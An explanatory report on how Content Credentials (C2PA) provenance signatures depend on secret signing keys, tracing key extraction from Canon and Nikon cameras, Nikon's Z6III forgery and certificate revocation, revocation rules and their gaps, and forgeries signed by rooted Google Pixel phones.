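# Signing-key compromise as a threat to content provenance credentials

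## How Content Credentials depend on signing keys, and the first camera keys to be extracted

Content Credentials are signed records that cameras, phones, editing programs and AI image generators attach to a picture, video or other file to state how it came about. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body of more than 300 organisations and individuals, writes the standard behind them, which is also called C2PA. "Provenance" means a file's history, including which device or program made it and what happened to it afterwards. Software called a validator checks the record and shows the result to anyone interested, such as a newspaper reader or a picture editor.

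Content Credentials depend on control of the signing keys, which are secret numbers. Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a fake photograph of a burning oil terminal, then uses a key copied from a real camera to attach a signed record saying that the camera took it on Tuesday afternoon. The validator will report that the image is a camera photograph, unaltered since capture. The forger signed the record with the same key the camera uses, so they didn't need to break the cryptography or exploit a fault in the validator.

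How serious this is depends on what people use the records for. The white paper *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026) advises against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. C2PA's own white paper, *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (2025), says the technology is no "cure-all for misinformation" and belongs beside fact-checking, media literacy and forensic analysis.

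### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file. Changing one pixel of an image changes its hash, and if the procedure is sound, nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. A hash alone protects very little, because anyone who alters the image can compute a new hash.

The signer holds a private key (the signing key) and publishes a matching public key. The signer's device computes a signature from the private key and a hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature and hash belong together, but not to produce a signature.

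A public key is a number that does not identify its owner, so a certificate ties it to a named product or organisation. An organisation called a certificate authority, or issuer, checks the applicant and then signs this short document. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the same type that web browsers use to recognise sites. The issuer also has a signing key and a certificate for it, sometimes from another issuer higher up. These certificates form a chain, and somebody has to decide which issuers a chain may end at.

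### One photograph, step by step

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (version 2.3, December 2025), uses a photograph from a C2PA-enabled camera or phone as its worked example. The camera here is the "claim generator", the standard's term for any device, app or service that builds the record.

The camera first writes a set of statements, called assertions, such as details of the camera and a thumbnail of the picture. It must include one assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that holds a hash of the file, which ties the record to that specific picture. The camera then writes a claim, which lists the assertions and includes a hash of each, and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, the technical name for a single Content Credential, and the camera embeds the manifest in the image file.

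Suppose a forger without the private key changes the picture. The file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The forger can write in the new hash, but then that assertion no longer matches its own hash in the claim. The forger can correct the claim too, but then the signature is no longer valid, and only the private key can produce a new one. A forger who has the key can complete every step, so the nested hashes prevent this kind of forgery only while the key stays secret.

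(Anyone can also delete the manifest altogether. C2PA offers no protection against that, and the picture then simply has no credential.)

A signature contains no reliable date, because a camera's owner can set its clock to any time. The camera can therefore send a hash to an independent server, called a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. *Trust lists*, a page from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for Content Credentials, compares this to the work of a notary. The time-stamp shows that the manifest existed by that time, but not when the picture was taken. A camera without a connection can get its time-stamp later, provided its certificate has not yet expired. Time-stamps are mainly useful for old pictures, because they let a validator establish, years after a certificate has expired, that the signature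 was made while the certificate was valid.

The validator goes through the same structure from the other end. C2PA, in its threat document *Security Considerations*, distinguishes three results:

- *Well-formed*: the software can read the manifest without syntax errors.
- *Valid*: the hashes and the signature match, the certificate was within its period of validity, and the issuer has not revoked it, that is, withdrawn it early.
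- *Trusted*: the chain of certificates leads up to an issuer on C2PA's trust list, the list of issuers that all C2PA validators must recognise.

A manifest that passes all three checks shows that someone or something with the use of a particular private key signed this record for this file, and that a recognised issuer had tied the key to a named product. To infer that the camera signed it, a reader must assume that nobody else has the key. To infer that the file is a real capture, the reader must also assume that the camera signs only what its sensor records. Even a real capture can deceive, as in C2PA's own example of a photograph of a high-definition television screen. The camera correctly signs what came through the lens, but the viewer mistakes a television picture for a real event.

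C2PA's white paper describes validation as a check on whether the record is intact and comes from a recognised signer, not on whether it is true. Since version 2.0 of the standard, the signer has been the device or program rather than a person. A photographer who wants to be named in the record needs a separate identity statement, whose reliability must be assessed separately.

### The Canon and Nikon keys

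The assumption that nobody else has the key had failed twice more than a decade before the first camera with Content Credentials went on sale. Canon and Nikon had each built a proprietary system for proving that a digital photograph was unaltered, intended for police forces, insurers and news agencies. ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes forensic software, broke both systems.

Canon's cameras were the first to have their signing keys extracted. On 30 November 2010, ElcomSoft announced in a press release, *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010), that it had extracted the keys and used them to sign altered pictures, which Canon's own verification kit accepted as originals. According to the release, the weakness affected every Canon camera with the signing feature, from consumer models up to the EOS-1D Mark IV.

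The explanation followed in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, conference slides by ElcomSoft researcher Sklyarov (2011). Canon used a shared secret instead of a key pair, so the same key both produced the authentication code and checked it. In the older version of the system, every camera of a given model carried the same key, so the key from one EOS 30D was enough to forge data for any EOS 30D. Computerworld, citing the slides, reported that the camera stored the key in readable form in its working memory and in disguised form in its permanent memory.

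Canon's newer version gave each camera its own key, but with the key and identifying numbers of one camera, Sklyarov could forge data for any other camera that used that version. Individual keys limit the damage only if the verifier ties each key to one device, and Canon's evidently did not. According to the slides, which are more cautious than the press release on this point, ElcomSoft could not yet forge data for older models whose key it had not extracted.

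Sklyarov thought that Canon could do nothing for the cameras already on sale. For future cameras, he recommended a separate chip that computes the code and never reveals the key. He also recommended that the camera refuse to run anyone else's software, because an attacker could otherwise use the chip to sign images without extracting the key.

The Nikon case came five months later. Nikon had used real public-key signatures, a better design than Canon's. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011), written for ElcomSoft, describes how the camera computed one hash of the image and another of the accompanying data and signed both with a private key. Nikon's checking software needed only the public key. The design still failed because the private key was in the camera and ElcomSoft could extract it. Katalov concluded that the extraction undermined the signatures of all nine current Nikon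 models with the feature, from the D200 to the D3X. This conclusion makes sense only if the models shared a key or Nikon's software accepted one model's key for another.

According to ElcomSoft (2011), someone with the key could sign any picture, whether altered, edited "or even computer-generated", though the last of these was an afterthought at the time.

ElcomSoft stood to gain from publicity, and its announcements were strongly worded (its chief executive called Canon's guarantee "truly worthless"). But it also published forged pictures that anyone with the manufacturers' checking products could test. Canon eventually acknowledged in an undated customer notice, *Alteration of image originality verification data*, that three of its checking kits could accept retouched images as authentic. According to Katalov, Nikon sent only a standard reply referring ElcomSoft to its dealer. A repair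 would have required new key storage, a new key, and an update to the checking software so that it rejected the old key.

### A home-made Leica certificate

Content Credentials improve on these systems because their design is public, their signatures use key pairs, and their certificates can give each device an identity that can later be withdrawn. The Leica M11-P, the first camera with the feature, carries an individual certificate, according to *Content Credentials*, a case study by the German state printer Bundesdruckerei. Bundesdruckerei's subsidiary D-Trust supplied the certificates. Yet within weeks of the camera's launch in 2023, a writer had produced a convincing fake Leica photograph without using Leica's keys.

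Hackaday's *Falsified Photos* (2023) describes how its writer made a key pair and personally issued a certificate for it under the name "Leica Camera AG". The writer then used them to sign a picture from a Game Boy Camera, a 1990s toy, with metadata from a genuine M11-P photograph. Adobe's public checking site reported that the picture came from a Leica and that Leica Camera AG had signed it, and displayed the red Leica logo.

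In the terms above, the forgery was well-formed and valid, because its signature matched the public key in the certificate. But the certificate didn't chain to a trusted issuer, and the site apparently didn't check for one. The article's writer guessed that it only searched for "Leica" in the signer's name. Several readers correctly objected in the comments that this was a fault of the website and left the cryptography intact, but the red logo could still mislead anyone who saw it. A certificate that anyone can make for themselves doesn't establish who signed an image. Until validators agree on whose certificates to accept, a forger doesn't need to steal a signing key.

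C2PA responded in two stages. Version 2.0 of the standard established an official trust list in January 2024, but for some time C2PA used an unofficial list that it maintained internally. According to its conformance page, C2PA used this interim list to determine which certificates its Verify site treated as valid, so that unknown signers would not appear valid. In June 2025 C2PA soft-launched a conformance program, which governs the official list. Certificate issuers must meet a published certificate policy before they can join the list. Makers of cameras and software sign a legal agreement and, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, document how their product generates and stores keys and resists abuse. The certificate then records a grade for the product's security.

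The change took time to reach users. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, but the Verify site was still using it after that date. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a briefing from just before the program's launch, describes an initial focus on self-assertion, meaning that companies vouch for themselves instead of being inspected. A trust list also helps only if the validator uses it correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-48437*, a vulnerability record from 2026, lists improper certificate validation in older versions of the Content Authenticity Initiative's own software.

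Still, a validator that applies the list properly will reject the home-made Leica certificate, so an attacker now needs a signature from a key that a listed issuer has certified.

### Three ways to get such a signature

C2PA's threat document describes three.

In key theft, the attacker copies a signing key, for instance from a camera or a company's signing service, and can then attach a valid manifest to any file. ElcomSoft did this. The forgeries carry only the stolen key's identity, so a key from one manufacturer's camera cannot be used to impersonate another manufacturer. They continue to pass validation until the issuer revokes the certificate and the revocation reaches validators.

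In *key misuse*, the attacker leaves the key where it is and gets its rightful holder to sign something false. Methods in the document include feeding one's own image data into a camera between the lens and the processor, and adding statements to the record, such as a photographer's name that the manufacturer never checked. In 2025, an ordinary camera function was enough to misuse the key in Nikon's Z6III, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported. C2PA advises makers to verify where a signing request comes from and to reject any type of statement the product does not normally make. A chip that never releases its key prevents theft but does not by itself prevent misuse, which was the reason for Sklyarov's second recommendation.

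In *wrongful issuance*, the attacker persuades or tricks an issuer into certifying a key that the attacker already owns, so there is no key to extract. According to the threat document for version 2.2 of the standard, C2PA had set no requirements for how issuers hand out certificates. The certificate policy has since added such requirements, though issuers may not follow them in practice.

In the same document, C2PA assumes that attackers "do not have access to private keys", but adds that they may try to gain access by exploiting weaknesses. The promise that a validator will detect tampering holds only if the keys are safe, and the three threats describe what happens when they are not. C2PA places the enforcement of key secrecy outside the scope of the specification. Makers and issuers therefore have to keep the keys safe, and the conformance program is how they are held to this.

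### How much damage one key can do

The more a signing key covers, the more damage an attacker can do with it. Revoking a compromised key can also invalidate the credentials of authentic photographs along with those of forged ones.

| Key in the attacker's hands | What the attacker can forge | Honest records at risk when the key loses its trust |
|---|---|---|
| Key for a single photo | Any file, under that one certificate | One photo |
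| Key of one device | Any file, in the name of that device | The photos of one owner |
| Key shared by a whole model | Any file, as any camera of that model | The photos of every owner |
| An issuer's key | New certificates in names of the attacker's choice, and any file under them | Everything that depends on that issuer |

For a single forged picture, the first three rows are nearly equivalent. A viewer who wants to know whether the picture of the burning oil terminal came from a camera will see the product's name, and any one of these keys can put it there. Narrow keys make a forgery easier to clean up afterwards, though no less convincing, because an issuer can revoke one camera's certificate with much less hesitation than a key used in every camera of a popular model. C2PA therefore tells makers to reuse keys as little as possible.

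Using a new key for each photo looks best by this measure, and it also prevents photos from being linked through their certificates. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) points out that a certificate's serial number and public key help identify it, so anyone can link two pictures made with the same key. But new keys require a steady supply of new certificates, and an attacker who controls the device, or can impersonate it, may be able to request more. The issuer's decision about which devices deserve a certificate then becomes the thing to protect, a problem that arose in practice with Google's Pixel phones in 2026.

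Theft of an issuer's key is more serious than theft of a camera's key. The thief doesn't need to break into any camera, and can issue a certificate for a new made-up camera with each forgery, and each certificate will chain to the trust list. Revoking these certificates one by one achieves little, since the thief can issue more. For certificates that cannot be revoked individually, C2PA describes removing the issuer from the trust list, which invalidates every manifest that depends on that issuer, including the genuine ones.

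## 2025 to spring 2026: Nikon's forged photo and the weakness of revocation

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, making it the first Nikon product with Content Credentials. Photographers could register with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, apply for a certificate and load it onto the camera. Nikon (2025) aimed the feature mainly at media organisations and promised that users could prove "that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera". Eight days later, the company confirmed that the feature had a fault.

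Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found that the Nikon Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken. The cause was the camera's multiple-exposure feature, which overlays two or more frames and can take one of them from a raw file (unprocessed sensor data) already on the memory card. According to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025), the camera accepted any Z6III raw file, including files from a different camera.

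Horshack had two Z6IIIs, only one of which had a certificate. He photographed a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" on the uncertified camera, then moved its memory card to the certified one. The certified camera blended that file with a new frame, shot black with the lens cap on, and signed the result. PetaPixel reported that the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site accepted the picture, although everything visible in it came from the uncertified camera.

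Horshack's forgery was a case of key misuse. The camera correctly signed an image that should never have reached the signing step, and Horshack did not extract the key or break any cryptography. Nikon had stated in a footnote to its announcement that pictures edited in the camera would receive no credential, so the company had evidently thought about images that don't come straight from the sensor. It seems to have counted multiple exposure as shooting rather than editing.

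The first forgery was a photograph of a screen, a method that works on any camera. Later in September, Horshack made one without photographing a screen. He used Google's Gemini to generate a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got the certified camera to sign it. His account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* describes the result as a one-to-one digital copy of the source image, apart from a two-toned tint that he attributed to his own rudimentary colour conversion. ElcomSoft had briefly mentioned computer-generated pictures in 2011, and now a camera on general sale had signed one.

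### Suspension, then revocation

Nikon suspended the service within days of the first report, announcing it in a short notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). The suspension stopped more cameras from receiving certificates. However, cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which would have deleted the certificate, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*. A forger would therefore stay offline, and would not have been stopped by corrected firmware either, because a forger can decline to install it.

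In the second half of September, Nikon therefore emailed its registered users that it would invalidate every certificate loaded onto a camera since the launch. It told them that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". This also affected customers who had used the feature honestly. The fault had been there since the launch, so there were no earlier pictures that Nikon could exempt.

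Nikon also switched off signature verification in its own online systems for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Other checking sites kept accepting the forgeries. PetaPixel explained that the validation software could check for revocation but didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done all it could. The heise online columnist thought the damage was probably minor, since few people used Content Credentials yet.

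The sources disagree on when the revocation took effect. PetaPixel reported the failed checks by 22 September 2025, so Horshack's certificate, at least, must have been revoked by then. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* gives November 2025. But the paper is dated 23 April 2026, less than six months after the start of November, and it describes a test of the forged picture more than six months after the revocation. A September revocation fits both accounts better. Nikon may have revoked other certificates later, since its email announced the invalidation in the future tense.

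The service was taken offline "temporarily", but Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that it was still unavailable on 25 August 2026, almost exactly a year after its launch.

### What a validator must check and what it may skip

An issuer revokes a certificate by changing its status on a server. Files that carry the certificate stay the same, so validators have to find out about the change. C2PA uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for this. A program sends a query about one certificate, and the issuer's server returns a signed reply with the status "good", "revoked" or "unknown", the period the reply covers and, for a revoked certificate, the date of revocation.

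The query can happen at three points. The camera can make it just before signing and store the reply in the manifest. Someone can make it later and add the reply to the manifest, or the validator can make it when a viewer opens the picture.

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification makes very little revocation checking compulsory. It only recommends that a camera fetch and store a reply about its certificate's status. Validators must attempt to discover the status of the signer's certificate, but the specification limits the online query to cases where "the validator desires to verify the revocation status". A validator that chooses not to query records the code "skipped", and one that gets no answer records "inaccessible". Both codes are informational, so the manifest can still pass. The validator must reject the manifest, however, if a usable reply stored inside it gives the status as revoked.

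That last rule does little against a thief, because whoever has the key also builds the manifest and can leave out the reply. Without the reply, the validator can expose the forgery only through the optional online query.

C2PA made the query optional for privacy, because an observer who sees it can work out which picture someone is checking. The query identifies the photo if the certificate was issued for that photo alone, and points to the camera's owner if the certificate belongs to one camera. This could endanger someone viewing a picture their government has banned. Storing the reply in the manifest avoids the problem because the viewer doesn't have to contact anyone.

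But a camera without a network connection cannot fetch a reply about its certificate's status before signing. C2PA therefore lets others add both the status and the time-stamp later, an approach it compares to the European Union's standards for long-term electronic signatures. Requiring a stored reply in every manifest would close the thief's loophole, but photographs from an offline camera would remain invalid until the camera next connected.

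An older alternative is the certificate revocation list, a single file in which an issuer publishes all the certificates it has revoked. C2PA bars devices from using these lists because a validator would have to spend time downloading a whole list for every issuer it encounters, and because a list may be too large to store in a manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that this is the wrong choice even on privacy grounds. Everyone who downloads a list receives the same file, so the download doesn't reveal which picture they are checking. The privacy argument seems right, and C2PA's stated objections don't address it.

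Software developers have followed the permissive rules. Adobe's *c2pa 0.85.2*, the source code of a widely available library for Content Credentials, offers two policies. One lets the program go online to get a certificate's revocation status. The other keeps it offline and skips the revocation check if the manifest doesn't include the status.

### A key stolen in May

Suppose a thief copies a camera's signing key on 1 May, and the issuer finds out and revokes the certificate on 1 June. Three photos signed with that key have trusted time-stamps from April, May and July. Validators could treat them in three ways.

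| Time-stamp | Who may have signed | Validator that ignores revocation | Validator that rejects everything from a revoked certificate | Validator that compares dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Only the camera | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| May | The camera or the thief | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| July | The camera or the thief | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

A validator that ignores revocation accepts the thief's forgeries indefinitely, as the public checking sites did with the forged Nikon photos. Rejecting everything signed under the revoked certificate stops the thief but also discredits the April photo, which is certainly genuine. This would be a serious loss for a news agency with years of pictures from one camera. It was the right treatment for Nikon, because there was no period when the Z6III's credentials were certain to be genuine.

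Comparing dates keeps the April photo valid and blocks the July one, but it accepts a forgery from May. The issuer could backdate the revocation to 1 May if it can establish when the theft took place. Even that may not be enough, because the thief could have obtained an authentic "good" reply from the issuer's server during May and stored it in the forgery. A validator that relies on the stored reply does not check the corrected date.

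The validator also rejects a genuine photo if the camera took it in April but had no connection until July, because the time-stamp is then dated July.

C2PA intends validators to compare dates. According to its threat document, revocation can apply to only some of a certificate's signatures, depending on their time-stamps. Version 2.3 of the specification achieves this only in part. An April photo with both a time-stamp and a stored "good" reply remains acceptable. If the manifest has no stored reply and the validator goes online in August, the server returns "revoked" in a reply that covers a few days in August. C2PA accepts the earlier signature only if its time-stamp falls within those days, so the validator must reject the April photo, even though the issuer revoked the certificate weeks after the picture was taken.

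(Read literally, the same clause would reject an old photo even if the August reply were "good", because the time-stamp would again fall outside the reply's period. That can hardly be the intention.)

Comparing dates also makes validation depend on the time-stamping authority as much as on the issuer. A thief with the authority's key could backdate a July forgery to April. Yet C2PA does not require validators to check whether the authority's certificate has been revoked.

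### Removing an issuer

The threat document's last resort, removing an issuer from the trust list, invalidates honest manifests along with forged ones. The specification also has a milder option, in which C2PA gives the issuer's entry on the list an end date, after which validators no longer accept its signatures. Photos time-stamped before that date remain trusted, but photos without a time-stamp lose their trusted status as soon as the date passes, because the validator can only use the current date.

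The best-known precedent is from the web. In summer 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates for well-known sites. DigiNotar noticed and revoked some of them but missed one for Google, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. After this became public in late August, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the Dutch government had to quickly replace the DigiNotar certificates on its own websites. The company went bankrupt in September.

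DigiNotar's honest customers could get new certificates from another issuer, and their websites worked again. A photograph's owner could also sign the file again with a new certificate, but the new signature would show only that the file existed on the day of re-signing, not that a camera had taken it. Removing an issuer would therefore do more lasting harm to photographers than DigiNotar's removal did to websites, unless the photographs had time-stamps. C2PA discusses removal as a possibility but names no issuer that has been removed.

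### The UMBC analysis

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* is the most thorough outside examination of these rules. Its eleven authors come from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, image-forensics specialist Neal Krawetz's company. The study covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance program.

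Part of the work is a formal-methods analysis, the first for C2PA. In such an analysis, researchers describe a protocol as a mathematical model, with an attacker who can intercept, delete and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography. Software then searches for sequences of events that the rules permit but the designers did not want. The team tested C2PA against five goals, of which C2PA itself claims only the first two:

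- *Claim integrity*: validators detect tampering with the credential.
- *Weak file integrity*: validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
- *Time-stamp agreement*: the device that signed and the validator have the same time-stamp.
- *Validator consistency*: validators with the same version of the specification and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
- *Strong file integrity*: validators detect a change to any part of the file.

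*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concludes that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. C2PA never promised the last three, so for those the paper is criticizing C2PA's ambitions. The verdict on the first two rests mainly on the weakness of revocation. A conforming validator may accept a signature from a key known to be compromised, and a forger with that key can make any record match any file. C2PA could reply that its threat model assumes attackers do not have the keys, but its several pages of revocation rules would be unnecessary if that assumption always held.

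The formal analysis found the clearest technical fault in the time-stamps. A time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing the camera signs refers back to the time-stamp, so anyone can remove it and attach a new one. The validators the team tested displayed the new date without a warning. C2PA had already described this attack in its threat document, using the example of an attacker who redates a video so that a significant statement seems to follow an event it actually preceded. An honest time-stamping server certifies only the current time, so the new date can be later than the original but not earlier. A thief therefore can't backdate a July forgery to April, but an opponent of the photographer could give the honest April photo a July time-stamp, and a validator that compares dates would then reject it.

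A credential without a time-stamp also lapses when its certificate expires. The team cites a picture from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

The team tested validator consistency with Horshack's forgery. Adobe's Inspect site reported the signature as valid months after the revocation, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Verifieddit may therefore have rejected the picture for some other reason, so its verdict is weak evidence that any revocation check worked.

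Before the study appeared, C2PA had answered similar complaints by arguing that validators give wrong results when they don't follow the specification, and that the conformance program exists to prevent this. But a validator can follow the specification without checking for revocation. The UMBC team's paper, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, also says the program sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on what companies report about their own products, without testing them or reading their source code.

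According to the same paper, C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3. The team had complained that manifests did not record which version of the specification they followed, so two validators could apply different rules to the same file. C2PA now lets a device declare the version and has clarified how validators should handle OCSP replies, but it left the online check optional. The team judged that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

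## August to October 2026: forgeries signed by Google Pixel phones

Google avoided most of Canon's and Nikon's mistakes in its Pixel 10 phones. The phones keep their signing keys in a separate security chip, use each key for a single photo, and receive a certificate only after Google has checked the phone's state. In August 2026, security researcher David Buchanan nevertheless used a Pixel to sign an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph, without extracting a key.

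### The design of the Pixel 10

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025), written for Google, describes the system. The Pixel 10's camera app attaches a Content Credential to every JPEG photo it takes. Google chose this approach because research had found that when only AI-generated pictures are labelled, viewers wrongly assume that unlabelled ones are real. It wants to divide media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. The Google Photos app displays "Media captured with a camera" for an ordinary Pixel 10 photo, according to a Google help page.

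The main safeguard comes before the phone signs anything. The Titan M2, a security chip, creates a new key pair and keeps the private key inside. The phone then sends Google, which acts as the certificate authority, a key attestation, which is a hardware-signed report on the phone's own state. It tells Google four things:

- The chip itself created the private key.
- The phone is a genuine device that started up with an approved version of Android.
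- The operating system and other built-in software received their last security patches at a certain date.
- The app asking for a certificate is a registered one, such as Pixel Camera.

Google issues the certificate only if the report is satisfactory. The chip corresponds to the separate chip that Sklyarov had recommended to Canon, and the report corresponds to the ban on outside software that he had also recommended.

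C2PA grades this kind of protection with two assurance levels. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the level indicates how confident one can be that a product signs only what it is supposed to sign. The issuer records the level in the certificate. Google says level 2 requires hardware-based evidence about the device that is difficult to forge, such as key attestation. This implies that level 1 does not require such evidence. Pixel Camera achieved level 2, which Google said was possible for mobile apps only on Android. A product's level is a maximum, and the certificate for an individual device may state a lower one.

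Google also wanted to prevent anyone from using a shared key to link a person's photos, such as one posted anonymously and one posted under the photographer's real name. The Pixel 10 therefore uses each key and certificate for only one image. Google doesn't require a user account to issue certificates, and its issuing servers don't log internet addresses or other information that could tie a certificate to a person. Lynch and Hanna promise that even Google can't use the credentials to link a user's images.

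The Pixel 10 can issue its own trusted time-stamps when it has no connection. It keeps a clock that the user cannot adjust in a secure area of the phone, sets it from a trusted source while online, and relies on it offline until the phone is switched off. This solves the problem of an offline camera's certificate expiring before the camera can get a time-stamp, but no outside party confirms the time when the phone issues the time-stamp itself. Buchanan is sceptical of this feature but has not tested it.

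Lynch and Hanna wrote that the security of any credential depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, which in turn depends on current security patches.

### How a compromised phone passes the check

Buchanan's attack targets that condition. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) starts from the two ways to gain "root" (full control of an Android phone's operating system).

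The ordinary way to take control of a phone is to unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and install a modified version of Android. Key attestation reports the unlocked bootloader, and Google refuses to issue certificates. The other way is to exploit a flaw while the phone is running. The bootloader then stays locked, the installed software is still the manufacturer's, and the patch date does not change. Every item in the attestation report is correct, but the report cannot reliably reflect what happened after the phone started, so Google issues certificates to a phone that an attacker controls.

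The Titan M2 chip signs data that the operating system sends it on behalf of an app. An attacker with root access still can't read the key inside the chip, but can pose as the camera app and have the chip sign any data.

This is key misuse, like Horshack's Nikon forgery, but the forger has more freedom. Horshack had to pass his picture through the camera's multiple-exposure feature, while Buchanan could sign a finished file with any statements he chose about it.

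As a demonstration, Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a credential that described it as an unedited photograph straight from the Pixel Camera app. He also uploaded a video that YouTube labelled "Captured with a camera", although no camera had captured it. The label disappeared the same day. Buchanan assumed that Google, which owns YouTube, had removed it by hand, and he uploaded another video. He says he had reported the underlying problems to the relevant parties at least 90 days earlier.

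YouTube warned on its help page for the label that someone might film a screen showing synthetic content, according to a quotation in a discussion of the article on the programmers' forum Hacker News. One commenter pointed out that the page mentioned none of the other known weaknesses.

Buchanan first signed his demonstrations using a hardware attack. A public tool that exploits a software flaw later made the hardware unnecessary. He tested that tool on the Pixel 8a and 9a, which are cheaper and older than the Pixel 10. He presents his work as an attack on the strongest implementation available because Pixel Camera has assurance level 2, but older phones' certificates may list a lower level. His evidence against the Pixel 10 itself is therefore indirect.

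It is still fairly strong, since the gap in attestation does not depend on the model and other researchers have broken into the Pixel 10. Google Project Zero (2026), Google's vulnerability research team, had shown that an attacker could gain root on a Pixel 9 with two exploits and no action by the owner. Adapting the first exploit to the Pixel 10 was "fairly straightforward". Kovacs (2026) reported that contestants at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition in Ireland, earned $560,000 for Pixel 10 exploits in October.

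### Whether Google can repair it

Buchanan concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way nobody can realistically patch. This is partly right, but software flaws and hardware faults need to be considered separately.

Google can patch software flaws and, because attestation includes patch dates, refuse certificates to phones that lack the latest update. That would shut out anyone relying on an old exploit, but it works only if the patch arrives before the exploit, which did not happen in 2026.

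The public tool used GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499), a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of Android. According to Penligent (2026), a security company, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the device. This is an obstacle for someone attacking a stranger's phone, but not for a forger, who owns the phone. Keenable's *CVE-2026-43499* gives 21 May 2026 as the flaw's publication date. Buchanan says the tool still worked on fully updated Pixels three months later. He blames this partly on large language models, which he thinks help people produce exploits faster than Google can ship patches.

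In July, right after another researcher had shared GhostLock, Schaumann's *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (2026) drew attention to a second kernel flaw that gives root on Android. Google's September update for Pixels fixed 110 vulnerabilities, according to Kaspersky's *110 vulnerabilities fixed in Google Pixel devices* (2026). In late November, *justafewbugs* (2026), by Li-Yates, who is in dispute with Google over unpaid rewards, listed more than a dozen reported flaws that were still present in the current Pixel software. A forger needs only one flaw that gives root, though not all of those listed would.

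Even if Google patched every flaw it knew about, unknown flaws would remain. Buchanan points out that governments and mobile forensics companies stockpile private exploits, and that these are the last groups one would want to be able to forge credentials. Private exploits for Pixels are certainly in use. In September, Google confirmed attacks on a "limited" number of phones through a modem-related flaw (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Pixel phones were exploited in 'targeted' attack related to modem*).

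The hardware attack is harder to repair because no update can replace the memory chips in phones already sold. Buchanan uses cheap equipment to physically disturb the phone's memory so that individual bits change value. He targets the page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. A changed bit there can give an ordinary program access to the operating system's memory.

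Buchanan's tests indicate, however, that an update can make the changed bits less useful. His attack worked on a Samsung A07 until a security update switched on a protection called RKP. Jamf's *From graphics driver to root shell* explains that RKP puts the page tables under the control of a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, which blocks all other attempts to write to them. RKP presumably doesn't prevent a bit from changing, but stops the attacker from using it to rewrite more page tables. Buchanan says that mitigation is possible in theory but not really in practice, and that his original method still works on Pixels. The Samsung result suggests that Google could at least block this method on phones already sold, though others may remain.

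The claim "cannot be realistically patched" is therefore too strong for any single attack but about right for the design as a whole. As long as the chip signs whatever the operating system submits, every new way of gaining root is also a new way of forging photographs. A lasting fix would have to let the signing hardware verify for itself that the data came from the sensor. Lynch and Hanna wrote in 2025 that Google was helping C2PA define higher assurance levels with protections "even deeper into hardware". Apple's rival system for the iPhone 18 Pro, which Gregory (2026) covers in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, is meant to sign pixel data at the moment of capture.

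On Hacker News, some commenters doubted that the attack mattered, because very few people would root a phone to fake a picture. Another replied that forgers wouldn't have to root a phone themselves, since a website could accept pictures from anyone and sign them with a rooted phone. The second argument is better, because the difficulty of rooting a phone limits how many people can set up such a service but not how many can use it.

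### Revoking certificates that cover one photo

The Pixel uses each certificate for only one photo, so if Google revokes a forged photo's certificate, only that photo loses its credential. In Nikon's case, revocation also affected customers' genuine pictures.

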